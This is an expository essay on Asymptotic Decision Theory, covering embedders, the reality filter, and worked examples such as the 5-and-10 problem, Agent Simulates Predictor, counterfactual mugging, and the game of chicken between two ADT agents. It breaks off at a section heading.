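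A list can also lack E but contain another embedder that gives the real payoff for taking the ten. Suppose the list is F and H, where H gives 0.1 for the five and 0.8 for the ten. If the market predicts that the agent will take the ten, H gives the real payoff and F doesn't, so the agent takes the ten. If the market predicts the five, F gives the real payoff and H is off by 0.3, so the agent takes the five. Either prediction is self-fulfilling, and the algorithm has no way to select the better one. Adding E to the list would remove the bad outcome, since E gives the real payoff whichever bill the agent takes.

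One could object that ADT solves the 5-and-10 problem by assuming the hard part, since whoever wrote the list had already specified what would happen if the agent took the ten. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general. People find the right answer easily because they look at the problem from outside, where they can swap one agent for another. This requires them to have already divided the world into an agent and everything else, with a hole where the agent goes, "which is most of the work!" From inside the problem, the agent cannot observe how its payoff depends on its choice. An embedder is a world in which the hole for the agent has already been made.

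*EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* proposes a solution that doesn't need a list of embedders. It keeps the rule of evidential decision theory (EDT), which is to take the action with the highest conditional expected payoff, and uses an idealised black box to answer questions about conditional probabilities. The post calls the state in which the agent is certain to take the five "extremely unstable", because the agent's conditional expectations become exactly right as soon as it gives the ten any probability. The proposal therefore accepts only states that are limits of states in which every answer the black box could give has nonzero probability. The post counts three earlier solutions to the 5-and-10 problem, all based on counterfactuals, meaning a separate account of what would happen if the agent acted differently, which a list of embedders also provides.

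A second objection concerns the reality filter, which tests an embedder only on what the agent actually does. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* argues that this is the wrong test, and that an embedder should have to match reality when the strategy that the agent finally selects is in the slot. A commenter on that post turned this into a formula. If π is the strategy that does best in F, then F should pass only if

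𝔼(F(π)) ≈ 𝔼(F(agent)) ≈ 𝔼(U)

The commenter called this a necessary condition for reasonable counterfactuals but doubted that it was sufficient.

The 5-and-10 problem confirms that doubt. If F is the only embedder, π is "always take the five" and all three quantities are 0.4. F passes the stricter test because its only error is about the strategy it leads the agent to reject.

The test can also do harm when E is available. Suppose the list is E and F again, and the market expects the agent to take the five. For E, π is "always take the ten", so the first quantity is 0.8 while the other two are 0.4. E is the correct embedder, but it fails because it offers more than the agent currently gets. F passes, and the agent stays with the five. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* suggested that a stricter check might turn ADT into something like LIDT, and in this example it does bring back LIDT's original error.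 The test has to allow embedders that offer more than the agent has so far received, because otherwise none are left for optimism to select.

The main defence of ADT is that the list doesn't have to single out the right answer. In the 5-and-10 problem, whoever writes the list doesn't need to know what the bills are worth. Suppose payoffs come in steps of 0.1 from 0 to 1. There are 11 × 11 = 121 possible tables for two bills, and a finite list can hold them all. One of them is E, and 40 give at least one bill a payoff above 0.8. The agent has to rule out those 40 by acting and comparing payoffs.

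The deterministic agent of Sunehag and Hutter finds the correct table in two turns. It starts with a table that gives 1 for one of the bills and takes that bill. The payoff eliminates every table that gave a different value for that bill, which leaves 11. The most favourable of these gives 1 for the other bill, so the agent takes that bill next, which leaves only the correct table. The same list is harder for ADT because it includes the table with 1 for the five and 0.7 for the ten, which only the refined filter rules out.

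Sunehag and Hutter proved that, for any finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one, their agent does as well as any agent could from some turn onwards. Because the list is finite, the agent eventually stops deleting hypotheses. From then on it receives exactly what its current hypothesis predicts. It chose that hypothesis because the best payoff possible under it was at least as high as under any other on the list, including the true one. The agent therefore gets the best payoff that the true environment allows, even if its current hypothesis is false.

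They also bounded the time this takes. Let M be the number of hypotheses and γ the factor by which the agent discounts each further turn. The agent's total discounted payoff falls short of the best possible by more than η on at most M × ln(η(1 − γ))/(γ − 1) turns. With three hypotheses, a discount factor of 0.9 and η = 0.1, that is 138 turns. In environments that involve chance, the agent deletes a hypothesis when the observations are far less likely under it than under the best hypothesis, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

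The theorem doesn't apply directly to ADT, because it concerns agents that are outside their environment and delete hypotheses permanently, and it involves no market whose estimates may be wrong. But it shows that an agent can find the right behaviour through optimism and refutation as long as its list includes the true hypothesis. The agent can also keep a false hypothesis forever without losing anything, provided the true one is there to compete with it. F has no such competitor when it is the only hypothesis on the list.

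In the 5-and-10 problem, the list must supply the assumption that the only thing about the agent that affects the payoff is which bill it takes. This is easy to write down because the agent's choice enters the problem in only one place. Demski and Garrabrant describe the problem as cutting one agent-shaped piece out of the world. They contrast it with problems like Newcomb's, where the world contains several pieces of roughly that shape, such as a predictor's model of the agent, and someone has to decide which of them the choice should replace.

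## Why does it do well against a predictor weaker than itself?

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only an opaque box (action 1) or both the opaque box and a transparent one (action 2). The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Agent Simulates Predictor is a version in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. *Where does ADT Go Wrong?* calls the correct solution of this version ADT's main success.

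The extra computing power can make the agent poorer. An agent that simulates the predictor finds out what is in the opaque box, and whatever it finds, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can use the same reasoning to work out that the agent will take both boxes. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

The 2015 post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* analyzes this for agents that reason by proof, and credits a formal model to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent uses the standard axioms of arithmetic and can search through as many proofs as it likes. The predictor uses the stronger axioms of set theory but can only search for proofs up to a certain length. It proves that the agent will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque one empty. If the two swap axioms and search limits, the agent takes only the opaque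 box and finds $1,000,000 in it. The stronger axioms let the agent prove that the predictor's proofs are reliable, and therefore that the opaque box is full if the agent takes only that box.

A commenter on that post suggested that taking both boxes may even be right in the first case, because the agent can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent can prove it would get nothing by taking one box.

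For agents that use logical inductors, strength of axioms and computing power come to the same thing. As *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) explains, a market with enough computing time learns to trust the results of stronger axioms. Diffractor's 2018 version therefore uses the agent's own market as the predictor:

U_t = $1,000 if the agent takes action 2, plus $1,000,000 × P_t(A_t = 1)

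The market sets its prices before the agent uses them to compute an action, so the market can't always predict that action. In particular, it can't predict on which days LIDT will explore.

### How LIDT talks itself out of a million dollars

The table shows LIDT's payoffs at three market probabilities. The figures are illustrations and assume that LIDT explores on 1% of days.

| LIDT's usual behaviour | P_t(A_t = 1) | Payoff for action 1 | Payoff for action 2 |
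|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Either action, equally often | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Action 2 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |

The market's probability is the same whether or not the agent explores, so action 2 looks $1,000 better in every row. An agent that starts in the top row therefore moves down to the bottom row and stays there, as in Garrabrant's variant that rewarded the agent for being expected to take the five.

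Each percentage point the probability falls costs the agent $10,000 a day. The extra days on which it takes action 2 bring in an average of $10. The agent compares the two actions at a given market probability, without accounting for how its general behaviour affects that probability.

A predictor that could foresee exploration even slightly would stop the slide. Action 1 looks better if the predictor's average probability for action 1 is more than 0.1 percentage points higher on days when the agent takes action 1 than on days when it takes action 2. But LIDT explores in a way that no efficient trader can predict, so against its own market the difference shrinks to zero.

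Garrabrant describes the same decline in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. An LIDT agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If they start by cooperating, the agent gains from its occasional random defections because the opponent can't predict them. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to predict this, and they stop cooperating.

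Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved a related result about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. If a learner estimates the value of each action in a Newcomb-like problem, it can't converge to a policy unless every action the policy chooses is optimal given that policy. "Always take action 1" fails this condition here, since an agent known to follow it would get $1,001,000 by taking action 2 once.

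### What happens when the strategy goes into the predictor's view

The agent's choice appears in two places in this problem, in the action itself and in the prediction. Whoever writes an embedder has to decide whether a new strategy should replace the agent in both places or only in the first. The two possibilities are:

- E_t(a) = $1,000 if strategy a takes action 2, plus $1,000,000 × P_t(strategy a takes action 1)
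- F_t(a) = $1,000 if strategy a takes action 2, plus $1,000,000 × P_t(the ADT agent takes action 1)

In E, the predictor predicts whichever strategy is in the slot, while in F it always predicts the ADT agent. Suppose the market gives even odds on what the ADT agent will do but correctly predicts the two constant strategies.

| Strategy in the slot | Payoff in E | Payoff in F |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
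| Always 2 | $1,000 | $501,000 |

The argmax agent for E copies "always 1". The market learns this, and E's expected payoff for its own argmax agent approaches $1,000,000. Diffractor concludes that an ADT agent that learns to use this embedder will converge to taking action 1.

This also works if the agent starts out in the state where LIDT gets stuck. Suppose E is the only embedder and the market is nearly certain that the agent will take action 2. The expected real payoff is then about $1,000, and E gives the same amount for an agent that takes action 2, so E passes the reality filter. The ADT agent acts on E and takes action 1, the market's probability for action 1 rises, and the payoff rises with it. LIDT would continue with such a change only if it earned more on the first day, whereas the ADT agent compares the payoffs the two strategies would get if the predictor had taken them into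 account.

*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* gives a similar explanation for the success. An ADT agent expects to get whatever reward the agent it copies would get. It doesn't switch to copying "always 2" because the predictor wouldn't give that agent any money. The post calls LIDT's reasoning more realistic, since on any particular day the agent would get more by taking both boxes, but reasoning this way leaves LIDT with less money.

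The 2018 definition gives an embedder only an action, not the strategy behind it, so E has to treat the prediction as certain. It pays $1,000,000 for action 1 and $1,000 for action 2. On a single day, E's payoff can differ from the real one, which depends on a probability. But the filter compares expected payoffs, which are equal. If the market gives action 1 a probability of 30%, both are 0.3 × $1,000,000 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $300,700.

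Diffractor's conclusion has an important condition, which is that ADT must learn to use E. The reality filter doesn't ensure this. With the ADT agent itself in the slot, E and F both reduce to the formula for the real payoff, so both pass however the agent behaves. If F is the only embedder on the list, its argmax agent takes action 2. The ADT agent does the same and ends up with $1,000 a day, and nothing it observes ever counts against F. (If both are on the list they compete, much as two embedders do in the game of chicken.)

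This condition also resolves an apparent contradiction. According to a comment under *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, the argmax agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem as long as the predictor can't predict its exploration, for instance because the predictor uses the agent's own logical inductor. Diffractor's version has that same predictor, but Diffractor concludes that the argmax agent takes one box. Both claims are about the argmax agent for the true environment, but E and F equally qualify as the true environment. The comment is correct if the true environment is F, where the prediction stays fixed when the strategy changes, and Diffractor's conclusion is correct if it is E.

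The commenter also argued that matching the argmax agent for the true environment is a poor standard of success, because other agents may outperform that one. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent could meet that standard perfectly with respect to F and still earn only $1,000.

Some people doubt that an agent should be judged on this problem. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* accepts that the ordinary Newcomb's problem is fair, because the prediction depends only on what the agent decides, not how. But a weak predictor may misjudge an agent whose algorithm is too complex for it, so two agents that make the same choice could receive different payoffs. The objection has less force when the predictor is a market facing a long series of similar problems. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* points out that if the agent settles on one action, such a predictor eventually predicts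 that action every time. It can learn the action from the agent's record, however complicated the agent's code is.

### The hitchhiker and the blackmailer

Diffractor believes that the same feature lets ADT succeed on two other well-known problems, but puts the probability at 90% and gives no proof.

In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a traveller is stranded in a desert with no cash. A driver who can predict people's behaviour offers a lift to town if the traveller will pay $1,000 on arrival. Survival is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller. Once in town, the traveller gains nothing by paying, but a traveller who would refuse never gets the lift. An embedder that puts the strategy into the driver's forecast gives $999,000 for "always pay" and nothing for "never pay", so its argmax agent pays. The problem has the same structure as Agent Simulates Predictor, with a prediction first and a small sacrifice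 later.

In *XOR Blackmail*, by contrast, the agent does better by refusing to pay. A blackmailer can predict both the agent and some rare disaster that the agent can't observe directly. The blackmailer sends a letter demanding money if either the disaster has happened or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both (hence "XOR", the logical operation "exclusive or"). The letter truthfully explains all this.

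Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer wants $1,000. An agent that always refuses receives a letter only when the disaster has happened, and loses $10,000 on average. An agent that always pays suffers just as many disasters, but it gets a letter whenever there is no disaster, and paying costs it another $990 on average. So refusing is better. But once the letter has arrived, paying is associated with a loss of $1,000 and refusing with a loss of $1,000,000, so an agent that compares these conditional expectations pays.

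If an embedder puts the whole strategy into the blackmailer's forecast before anyone knows whether a letter will come, paying averages −$10,990 and refusing averages −$10,000. The argmax agent therefore refuses, as Diffractor expects.

There is reason to be less than 90% confident, though, because ADT can fail at XOR Blackmail if its list contains the wrong embedder, even if the right one is also there. Suppose the agent chooses after reading the letter, and its list contains an embedder in which paying prevents the disaster. This embedder is wrong about cause and effect, but on days with a letter, the disaster has happened exactly when the agent refuses to pay. The embedder therefore always gives the payoff the agent actually receives on those days, and it passes the reality filter. It also gives a loss of only $1,000 for paying, which is the best payoff available on such days, so the agent,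 choosing optimistically, uses this embedder and pays.

### Why it does not pay in counterfactual mugging

In *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just costs the agent $100.

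Diffractor reports that ADT doesn't pay. ADT evaluates strategies at the market's current prices, which already reflect the result of the toss. With the coin fixed at tails, "always pay" gives −$100 and "never pay" gives $0.

Adding an embedder that averages over both sides of the coin doesn't help. On tails days, this embedder gives the correct payoff of 0 as long as the agent refuses, so it passes the filter. But it also gives $4,950 for paying, which is $5,050 too high, so the agent pays on an ever smaller share of days, as with the embedder that overvalued the five. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, by contrast, an agent that pays has been rescued, so its payoff confirms the embedder that led it to pay. In counterfactual mugging, the reward for paying on tails comes only if the coin landed heads.

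Garrabrant formalised a problem of this type as the second major obstacle for LIDT. The agent again takes a 5 or a 10, and knows a random bit that the predictor doesn't. The payoff is the number it takes divided by 1,000. If the bit is 1, the agent also gets 0.1 times the predictor's probability that it would have taken the 5 if the bit had been 0. The best plan is to take the 5 when the bit is 0 and the 10 when it is 1, for an average of 0.0575. LIDT nearly always takes the 10 and gets about 0.01, because the prediction doesn't affect its payoff when the bit is 0, and when the bit is 1 it can no longer control what it would have done if the bit had been 0.

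The agent's trouble here is that it has learned the bit. The predictor's weakness plays no part, because Garrabrant made the predictor strong enough to foresee the agent's exploration. Garrabrant compares the problem to keeping secrets. Someone who wants to be able to hide a secret should sometimes act as if they had one even when they don't, though this may have social downsides. An agent that didn't yet know the bit would want to commit to taking the 5 when the bit is 0, so it would want to replace its own decision rule.

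One commenter on Diffractor's write-up suggested fixing ADT by using a small amount of computation to select which strategy to imitate and a large amount to run it. Suppose the coin is the parity of a far-off digit of π. A market that has run only briefly can't do better than even odds on the digit, so it values "pay if asked" at $4,950, and ADT selects that strategy. The strategy can then use the market's later, more accurate estimates for everything else.

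The commenter found this somewhat unsatisfying because there is no canonical way to decide how much less computation the first stage should use. If it uses too much, the market can already predict the digit and the agent refuses to pay. If it uses too little, the market's predictions may be so poor in general that it selects a foolish strategy. *Predictable Exploration* describes a similar two-stage choice, in which running the market for less time makes an agent more predictable but also less intelligent. The policy selection proposal uses the same idea.

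## Does it crash into a copy of itself in the game of chicken?

In the game of chicken, the other player also has something to win, whereas the predictor in Agent Simulates Predictor only makes a forecast. If the other player is also an ADT agent, both must choose at the same time by the same method. This game led researchers to set ADT aside for a while. Diffractor's rebuttal shows that two ADT agents don't always crash, but Diffractor also found an example in which they probably still crash on about one turn in ten.

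In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Diffractor's later example gives each driver these payoffs:

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Go straight | 1 | 0 |

If the other driver goes straight with probability q, going straight is worth 1 − q on average and swerving is worth 0.8. So going straight is better when q is below 20%, and swerving is better when q is above it. A driver can also try to win by committing first, for example by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. The other driver's best option is then to swerve, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

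### Copy, Spoofer and Delusion

An embedder for this game has to specify what the opponent does when a different strategy takes the first player's place. Abram Demski, one of the two authors of *Embedded Agency*, compared three possibilities in *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*:

- *Copy* puts the strategy in both players' places.
- *Spoofer* puts the strategy in the first player's place. The opponent is an ADT agent that believes, correctly, that it is playing against that strategy.
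- *Delusion* also puts the strategy in the first player's place. The opponent is an ADT agent that believes it is playing against another ADT agent, whatever it is really playing against.

Demski didn't coin the name "Delusion" and would have called it the real embedder. He kept the name because it is very debatable which embedder describes the real situation better. Delusion seems right if the opponent can't see whom it is facing, because replacing the first player then wouldn't change what the opponent does, but Spoofer seems closer if the opponent can inspect the first player. Copy treats the two players as two runs of one program, so changing one changes both.

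Demski's argument that ADT crashes doesn't depend on exact payoffs, but Diffractor's numbers make it easier to follow:

| Embedder | "Always swerve" | "Always go straight" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | 0.8 | 0 |
| Spoofer | 0.8 | 1 |
| Delusion, if ADT agents go straight | 0.8 | 0 |
| Delusion, if ADT agents swerve | 0.8 | 1 |

Spoofer gives 1 for "always go straight" because an ADT agent that knows it faces that strategy learns to swerve. Delusion's values depend on how ADT agents play against each other, because its opponent always plays that way.

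According to Demski, all three embedders pass the reality filter. With the ADT agent itself in the slot, each one describes the real game, in which an ADT agent plays against an ADT agent that knows it. The agent chooses optimistically among the three, so it picks Spoofer and goes straight, in effect committing itself and expecting its opponent to notice and swerve. Its opponent does the same, and both get 0.

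### Which part of the algorithm is to blame?

One answer is that chicken lies outside the conditions under which the original paper claimed good performance. Demski thought this was true but not very interesting, because it doesn't explain why the algorithm fails outside those conditions.

He also considered whether ADT goes wrong by assuming that it can get another agent's payoff by copying that agent's strategy. An agent that always goes straight would do well because its opponent would swerve, but when ADT copies the strategy, its opponent doesn't swerve. If this assumption were the problem, fixing it would probably make ADT fail in Agent Simulates Predictor, where its success depends on the same assumption.

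Demski blamed the filter in the part of the algorithm that selects the embedder. The part that compares strategies only uses the embedder it receives, and he argued that it wouldn't crash if it received Copy or Delusion. His stricter test puts the finally selected strategy in the slot. That strategy is "always go straight", for which Spoofer gives 1 while the agents really get 0, so the test would rule out Spoofer.

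The stricter filter has mixed results in chicken, as a calculation with the figures above shows. Suppose both agents always swerve and get 0.8. Copy passes because its best strategy is "always swerve" and it predicts 0.8 for that strategy. Spoofer and Delusion fail because they predict 1 for going straight. The filter therefore supports a sensible outcome once the agents have reached it. But suppose the agents start out crashing and get 0. Copy and Delusion fail because they predict 0.8 for their best strategy, swerving. Spoofer fails too, so the filter doesn't support crashing, but it leaves no embedder that would lead the agents to stop. The same test excluded the correct embedder in the 5-and-10 problem when the agent was taking the five.

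Demski's view of ADT had not changed by December 2017. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, he presented his new proposal as a way to solve Agent Simulates Predictor "without getting game theory horribly wrong".

### One embedder or three?

In September 2018, Diffractor replied that the argument uses the name "ADT" for two different agents. The real opponent has all three embedders on its list. The opponent inside Spoofer has only one, in which it plays against whatever strategy is in the first player's place. ADT learns to swerve if its list contains only "you are playing against an agent that goes straight", and to go straight if the list contains only "you are playing against an agent that swerves". The opponent inside Spoofer is therefore easy to manipulate, but the real opponent may not be.

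Suppose the agents with three embedders learn to go straight. They crash on every turn and get 0, while Spoofer keeps giving 1 because its simpler opponent would have swerved. With a gap that large, Spoofer fails the filter and the agents stop using it. The remaining two embedders, Copy and Delusion, both recommend swerving. Delusion does so because its opponent plays as the real agents do, and the real agents are going straight. The agents therefore swerve, which contradicts the assumption.

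This shows that two ADT agents can't settle into crashing every time, but it doesn't rule out frequent crashes. They can't settle into swerving either, because Delusion would then give 1 for going straight and would still pass the filter, so the agents would go straight.

The following figures don't come from Diffractor. Suppose the only strategies are "always swerve" and "always go straight", and let q be the market's probability that an ADT agent goes straight. Under Delusion, going straight is worth 1 − q, while under Copy no strategy is worth more than 0.8. So the agent goes straight when q is below 20% and swerves when it is above. As with the blue button, the price stays close to this threshold, and the agent goes straight on about 20% of turns. The two players run the same program on the same market prices, so they go straight on the same turns and crash every time they do. They average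 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is worse than the 0.8 they would get by always swerving.

Spoofer has dropped out by then, as Diffractor's rebuttal says it should. It gives 1 on the turns when the agents really crash, so its gap is 0.2, and it fails once the tolerance is smaller than that. Delusion causes the crashes. Even if it were the only embedder on the list, the agents would still go straight on 20% of turns. So, at least in the 2018 version of ADT, Demski's claim that Delusion would prevent a crash is true only in the sense that the agents don't crash every time.

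### Actions or agents

A commenter on Diffractor's write-up tried to rescue the original argument. The commenter noted that chicken between two ADT agents isn't well defined in the original theory, because an embedder can't contain an exact copy of the agent. But one can fix the accuracy parameter at the same value ε for both players and write that value into the embedders. The commenter argued that an embedder in which the opponent is ADT with parameter ε and knows who it is playing will then always pass the filter, because ADT is in fact playing against ADT. This embedder also gives a high payoff to a program called NeverSwerveBot, so the ADT agent copies that program and never swerves.

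Diffractor replied that "knows who you are" could mean two things. The opponent might be an ordinary ADT agent. It would then go straight whenever the real agent did, so swerving would be the best choice according to the embedder. Or the opponent might use only the embedder in which it faces whatever strategy is in the slot. Then NeverSwerveBot would indeed get a high payoff. But if the real agent also never swerved, the market's prices would come to reflect that the agent and NeverSwerveBot take the same action, and the predicted payoff in the embedder would be near 1 for both. The agent's real payoff would be 0, so the embedder would fail.

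The commenter had meant an opponent that uses only that one embedder, and replied that Diffractor was putting *actions* into the embedder where the argument required *agents*. An opponent that examines its rival can swerve for NeverSwerveBot and go straight against ADT, even though both rivals provably always go straight. The embedder then gives NeverSwerveBot 1 and ADT 0. ADT's real payoff is also 0, so there is no difference for the filter to detect. The commenter assumed that the embedder's payoff for ADT and the real payoff are provably equal. This holds only if the opponent inside the embedder behaves like the real one when facing ADT, which Diffractor's original rebuttal had denied for Spoofer.

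Diffractor then pointed to the original paper's continuity condition, which prevents an embedder from giving NeverSwerveBot 1 and ADT 0 if both always go straight. The commenter agreed that the condition rules out the embedder, and concluded that the answer might depend on whether ADT considers discontinuous embedders. The original optimality proof couldn't apply to a game of chicken that includes discontinuous embedders.

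The 2018 version has no continuity condition, but its embedders receive only an action, so they cannot distinguish NeverSwerveBot from an ADT agent that goes straight. Both versions therefore avoid always crashing by ruling out opponents that respond differently to two rivals that behave identically. This restriction matters when the players are programs, because one program can read another's source code and respond to how it is written.

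### Two embedders that are never wrong about the agent

Diffractor's example of a crash needs only Copy and Delusion, both of which are functions of actions. The example adds a third strategy to the list, which uses a random number generator in the environment to swerve 90% of the time. Each player gets its own random draw.

The 90% comes from Copy. If both players independently swerve with probability s, each gets 0.8 when it swerves and 1 when it goes straight while the other swerves. The average is

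0.8s + (1 − s)s = 1.8s − s²

This is highest at s = 0.9, where it equals 0.81. Always swerving gives 0.8, so a little randomness helps, because it occasionally lets one driver win without lowering the other's payoff. The argmax agent for Copy therefore uses the random strategy. Diffractor notes that offering other probabilities of swerving wouldn't change the result.

When the ADT agent is in the slot, Copy and Delusion become the same function, since both describe the agent playing against itself. Both give the real payoff and pass the filter however the agent behaves. Only the optimistic choice is left to select between them, and it can't settle on either.

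Suppose the agent predictably uses Copy. It swerves 90% of the time, so in Delusion the opponent goes straight only 10% of the time, and going straight is worth 0.9. This is more than the 0.81 the agent expects under Copy, so the agent switches to Delusion.

Suppose instead that the agent predictably uses Delusion. It goes straight when the market's probability of going straight is below 20%, and swerves when it is higher. (Diffractor's text has 80% here, the corresponding probability of swerving.) The probability settles at 20%, where going straight and swerving are both worth 0.8. The expected value under Copy is still 0.81, so the agent switches to Copy.

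The market therefore can't predict which embedder the agent will use. It could if one embedder had a clearly higher expected payoff than the other, so the two expected payoffs must converge. Copy's is 0.81, so Delusion's must approach 0.81 too.

Let p be the probability that the agent uses Delusion and goes straight. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p, it uses Copy and swerves 90% of the time. The opponent in Delusion swerves with probability 0.9(1 − p), which is also what Delusion gives for going straight. Setting 0.9(1 − p) equal to 0.81 gives p = 0.1. At this point Delusion values the strategies as follows:

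- going straight: 0.81
- swerving: 0.8
- swerving 90% of the time: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.801

So going straight is the best action under Delusion, by a narrow margin. The 10% rate is also self-correcting. If the agent used Delusion less often, opponents would swerve more, Delusion's predicted payoff would rise above 0.81, and the agent would use it more. If the agent used Delusion more often, Delusion's predicted payoff would fall below Copy's, and the agent would use it less.

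What the agents actually get is lower, because they both select the same embedder on the same turn:

| Embedder both agents use | Share of turns | What happens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | Each swerves with probability 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Delusion | 10% | Both go straight | 0 |

The overall average is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the agent gets less than the 0.81 that both embedders predict. Diffractor was moderately sure that this is the only stable state but had no proof.

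The average shortfall of 0.081 per turn doesn't shrink as the agent learns. In the 5-and-10 problem, the filter could detect the error in the embedder that overvalued the five, so a smaller tolerance meant fewer mistakes. But Copy and Delusion both have a gap of exactly zero, so no tolerance is small enough to exclude either.

### Why the filter cannot see the mistake

In *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, Diffractor traces the failure to the agent's uncertainty about its own choice. Before the choice, the market assigns a 90% chance to Copy and 10% to Delusion, and it applies the same odds to the opponent. At those odds the opponent swerves 81% of the time, so going straight looks like a good choice. But the agent goes straight for certain only when it has selected Delusion, and on those turns the opponent has selected Delusion too.

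Delusion thus gives 0.81 for the action "go straight", but if one puts the agent itself into Delusion, its payoff is 0 on the turns when it acts on Delusion. The reality filter checks Delusion's payoff for the agent itself averaged over all turns, which is correct, and never compares the 0.81 with the 0. Checking the agent's payoff separately for each embedder it might select doesn't help either, because Delusion correctly gives the agent 0 on the turns when both players go straight. Diffractor's later filter removes Delusion by directly comparing the action's value with the conditional payoff.

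Nearly all of the loss comes from the two players choosing alike, which Delusion leaves out. A further calculation, again not Diffractor's, shows this. Suppose that each player still used Copy 90% of the time and Delusion 10% of the time, but chose independently of the other. Each would swerve with probability 0.81, and the formula above gives 1.8 × 0.81 − 0.81² ≈ 0.802, which is less than 0.01 below the payoff from Copy's best strategy.

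The result doesn't depend on swerving being worth exactly 0.8. If swerving is worth c, for any c between 0 and 1, Copy's best strategy swerves with probability s = (1 + c)/2 and has a predicted payoff of s². Delusion's predicted payoff for going straight is s(1 − p), where p is how often the agents use Delusion. The two are equal when p = 1 − s, so the agents use Delusion exactly as often as Copy's random strategy goes straight, and their average payoff is s × s² = s³. With c = 0.5, the predicted payoff is about 0.56 and the actual payoff about 0.42. The agents would do better by always swerving whenever c is above roughly 0.24. Below that, swerving is worth so little that always swerving would earn them less than they get now, even with the crashes.

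### The same contest with a predictor

Agent Simulates Predictor also has two embedders that pass the filter no matter how the agent behaves. In E, the prediction follows the strategy in the slot, as in Copy. In F, the prediction stays fixed at the market's probability for the ADT agent, as in Delusion. The literature on ADT doesn't cover the case where both are on the list, but the method used for chicken gives an answer.

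Let x be the market's probability that the agent takes action 1, the opaque box alone. Under E, the best action is action 1, with a payoff of $1,000,000. Under F, the best action is always action 2, taking both boxes, with a payoff of $1,000 + $1,000,000x. The payoff under F is higher only when x is above 0.999, so the agent takes both boxes then and only the opaque box otherwise. As a result, x stays near 0.999, and the agent takes action 1 on about 99.9% of turns.

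The predictor then puts an average of $999,000 in the opaque box. The agent also takes the extra $1,000 on one turn in a thousand, which adds an average of $1 a turn, for a total of $999,001. An agent that always took action 1 would get $1,000,000, so F costs the ADT agent $999 a turn, or about 0.1%. LIDT ended up with around $11,000. ADT therefore still succeeds on this problem when F is on the list, as long as E is too.

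F does little harm here because the extra $1,000 is tiny compared with what the prediction is worth. Once the prediction falls by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected payoff under F can no longer exceed that under E. If the extra payment were larger, F's expected payoff would stay higher for longer, and the agent would act on F more often.

The prisoner's dilemma between two ADT copies has that form. Suppose each player gets 0.8 if the other cooperates, plus 0.2 for defecting. The expected payoff is 0.8 for cooperating under Copy and 0.2 + 0.8x for defecting under Delusion, where x is now the probability that an ADT agent cooperates. The payoff for defecting is higher when x is above 75%. The copies therefore cooperate on three quarters of turns and defect on the rest, always making the same choice, for an average of 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65. Two LIDT agents that had learned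 to defect would get about 0.2.

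## What if the environment penalises whatever the agent would choose?

In chicken, ADT agents do badly because their opponent happens to choose as they do. A predictor can cause the same kind of loss on purpose by predicting the agent's choice and making it the wrong one. Such problems are an obstacle to proving that ADT does at least as well as every strategy on its list.

### Problems aimed at one decision theory

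It is easy to invent a problem on which a given decision theory fails. *Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post by drnickbone, starts with one called Discrimination, which is Newcomb's problem with a different rule for the opaque box. The predictor, Omega, leaves the box empty if the agent uses timeless decision theory (TDT) and otherwise puts $1,000,000 in it. (A TDT agent chooses as if it were also choosing for every copy or simulation of itself.) We learn little about TDT from this, because a TDT agent finds the box empty whatever it chooses.

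drnickbone then looked for problems in which the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes. In the first, Omega has simulated a TDT agent facing the same problem, and has filled the opaque box only if the simulated agent took that box alone. A real TDT agent knows that it will choose as the simulation did, so it takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. Any other agent can work out that the box is full, take both and get $1,001,000. The gap is small, but Omega could put almost $1,000,000 in the transparent box, and the other agents would then get almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

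In the second problem, Omega puts $1,000,000 in whichever of ten boxes a TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. The agent may take one box. The best a TDT agent can do is take each box with equal probability. The money is then in box 1, and the agent has a 10% chance of getting it. Any other agent can follow this reasoning and take box 1.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* uses a simpler version, which Diffractor calls the evil problem. The agent must take exactly one of two boxes, and it has no source of randomness. One box is plain, and the other is shiny and worth $10 in itself. Omega predicts which box the targeted theory would take, leaves that box empty and puts $1,000 in the other. The targeted agent realises that whichever box it takes will be empty, so it takes the shiny one for the $10. Agents with other theories can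 predict this and take the plain box, which contains $1,000.

Omega doesn't check who is choosing, so any two agents that take the same box get the same payoff. The same method works against any decision theory that Omega can run.

### What the argmax agent does

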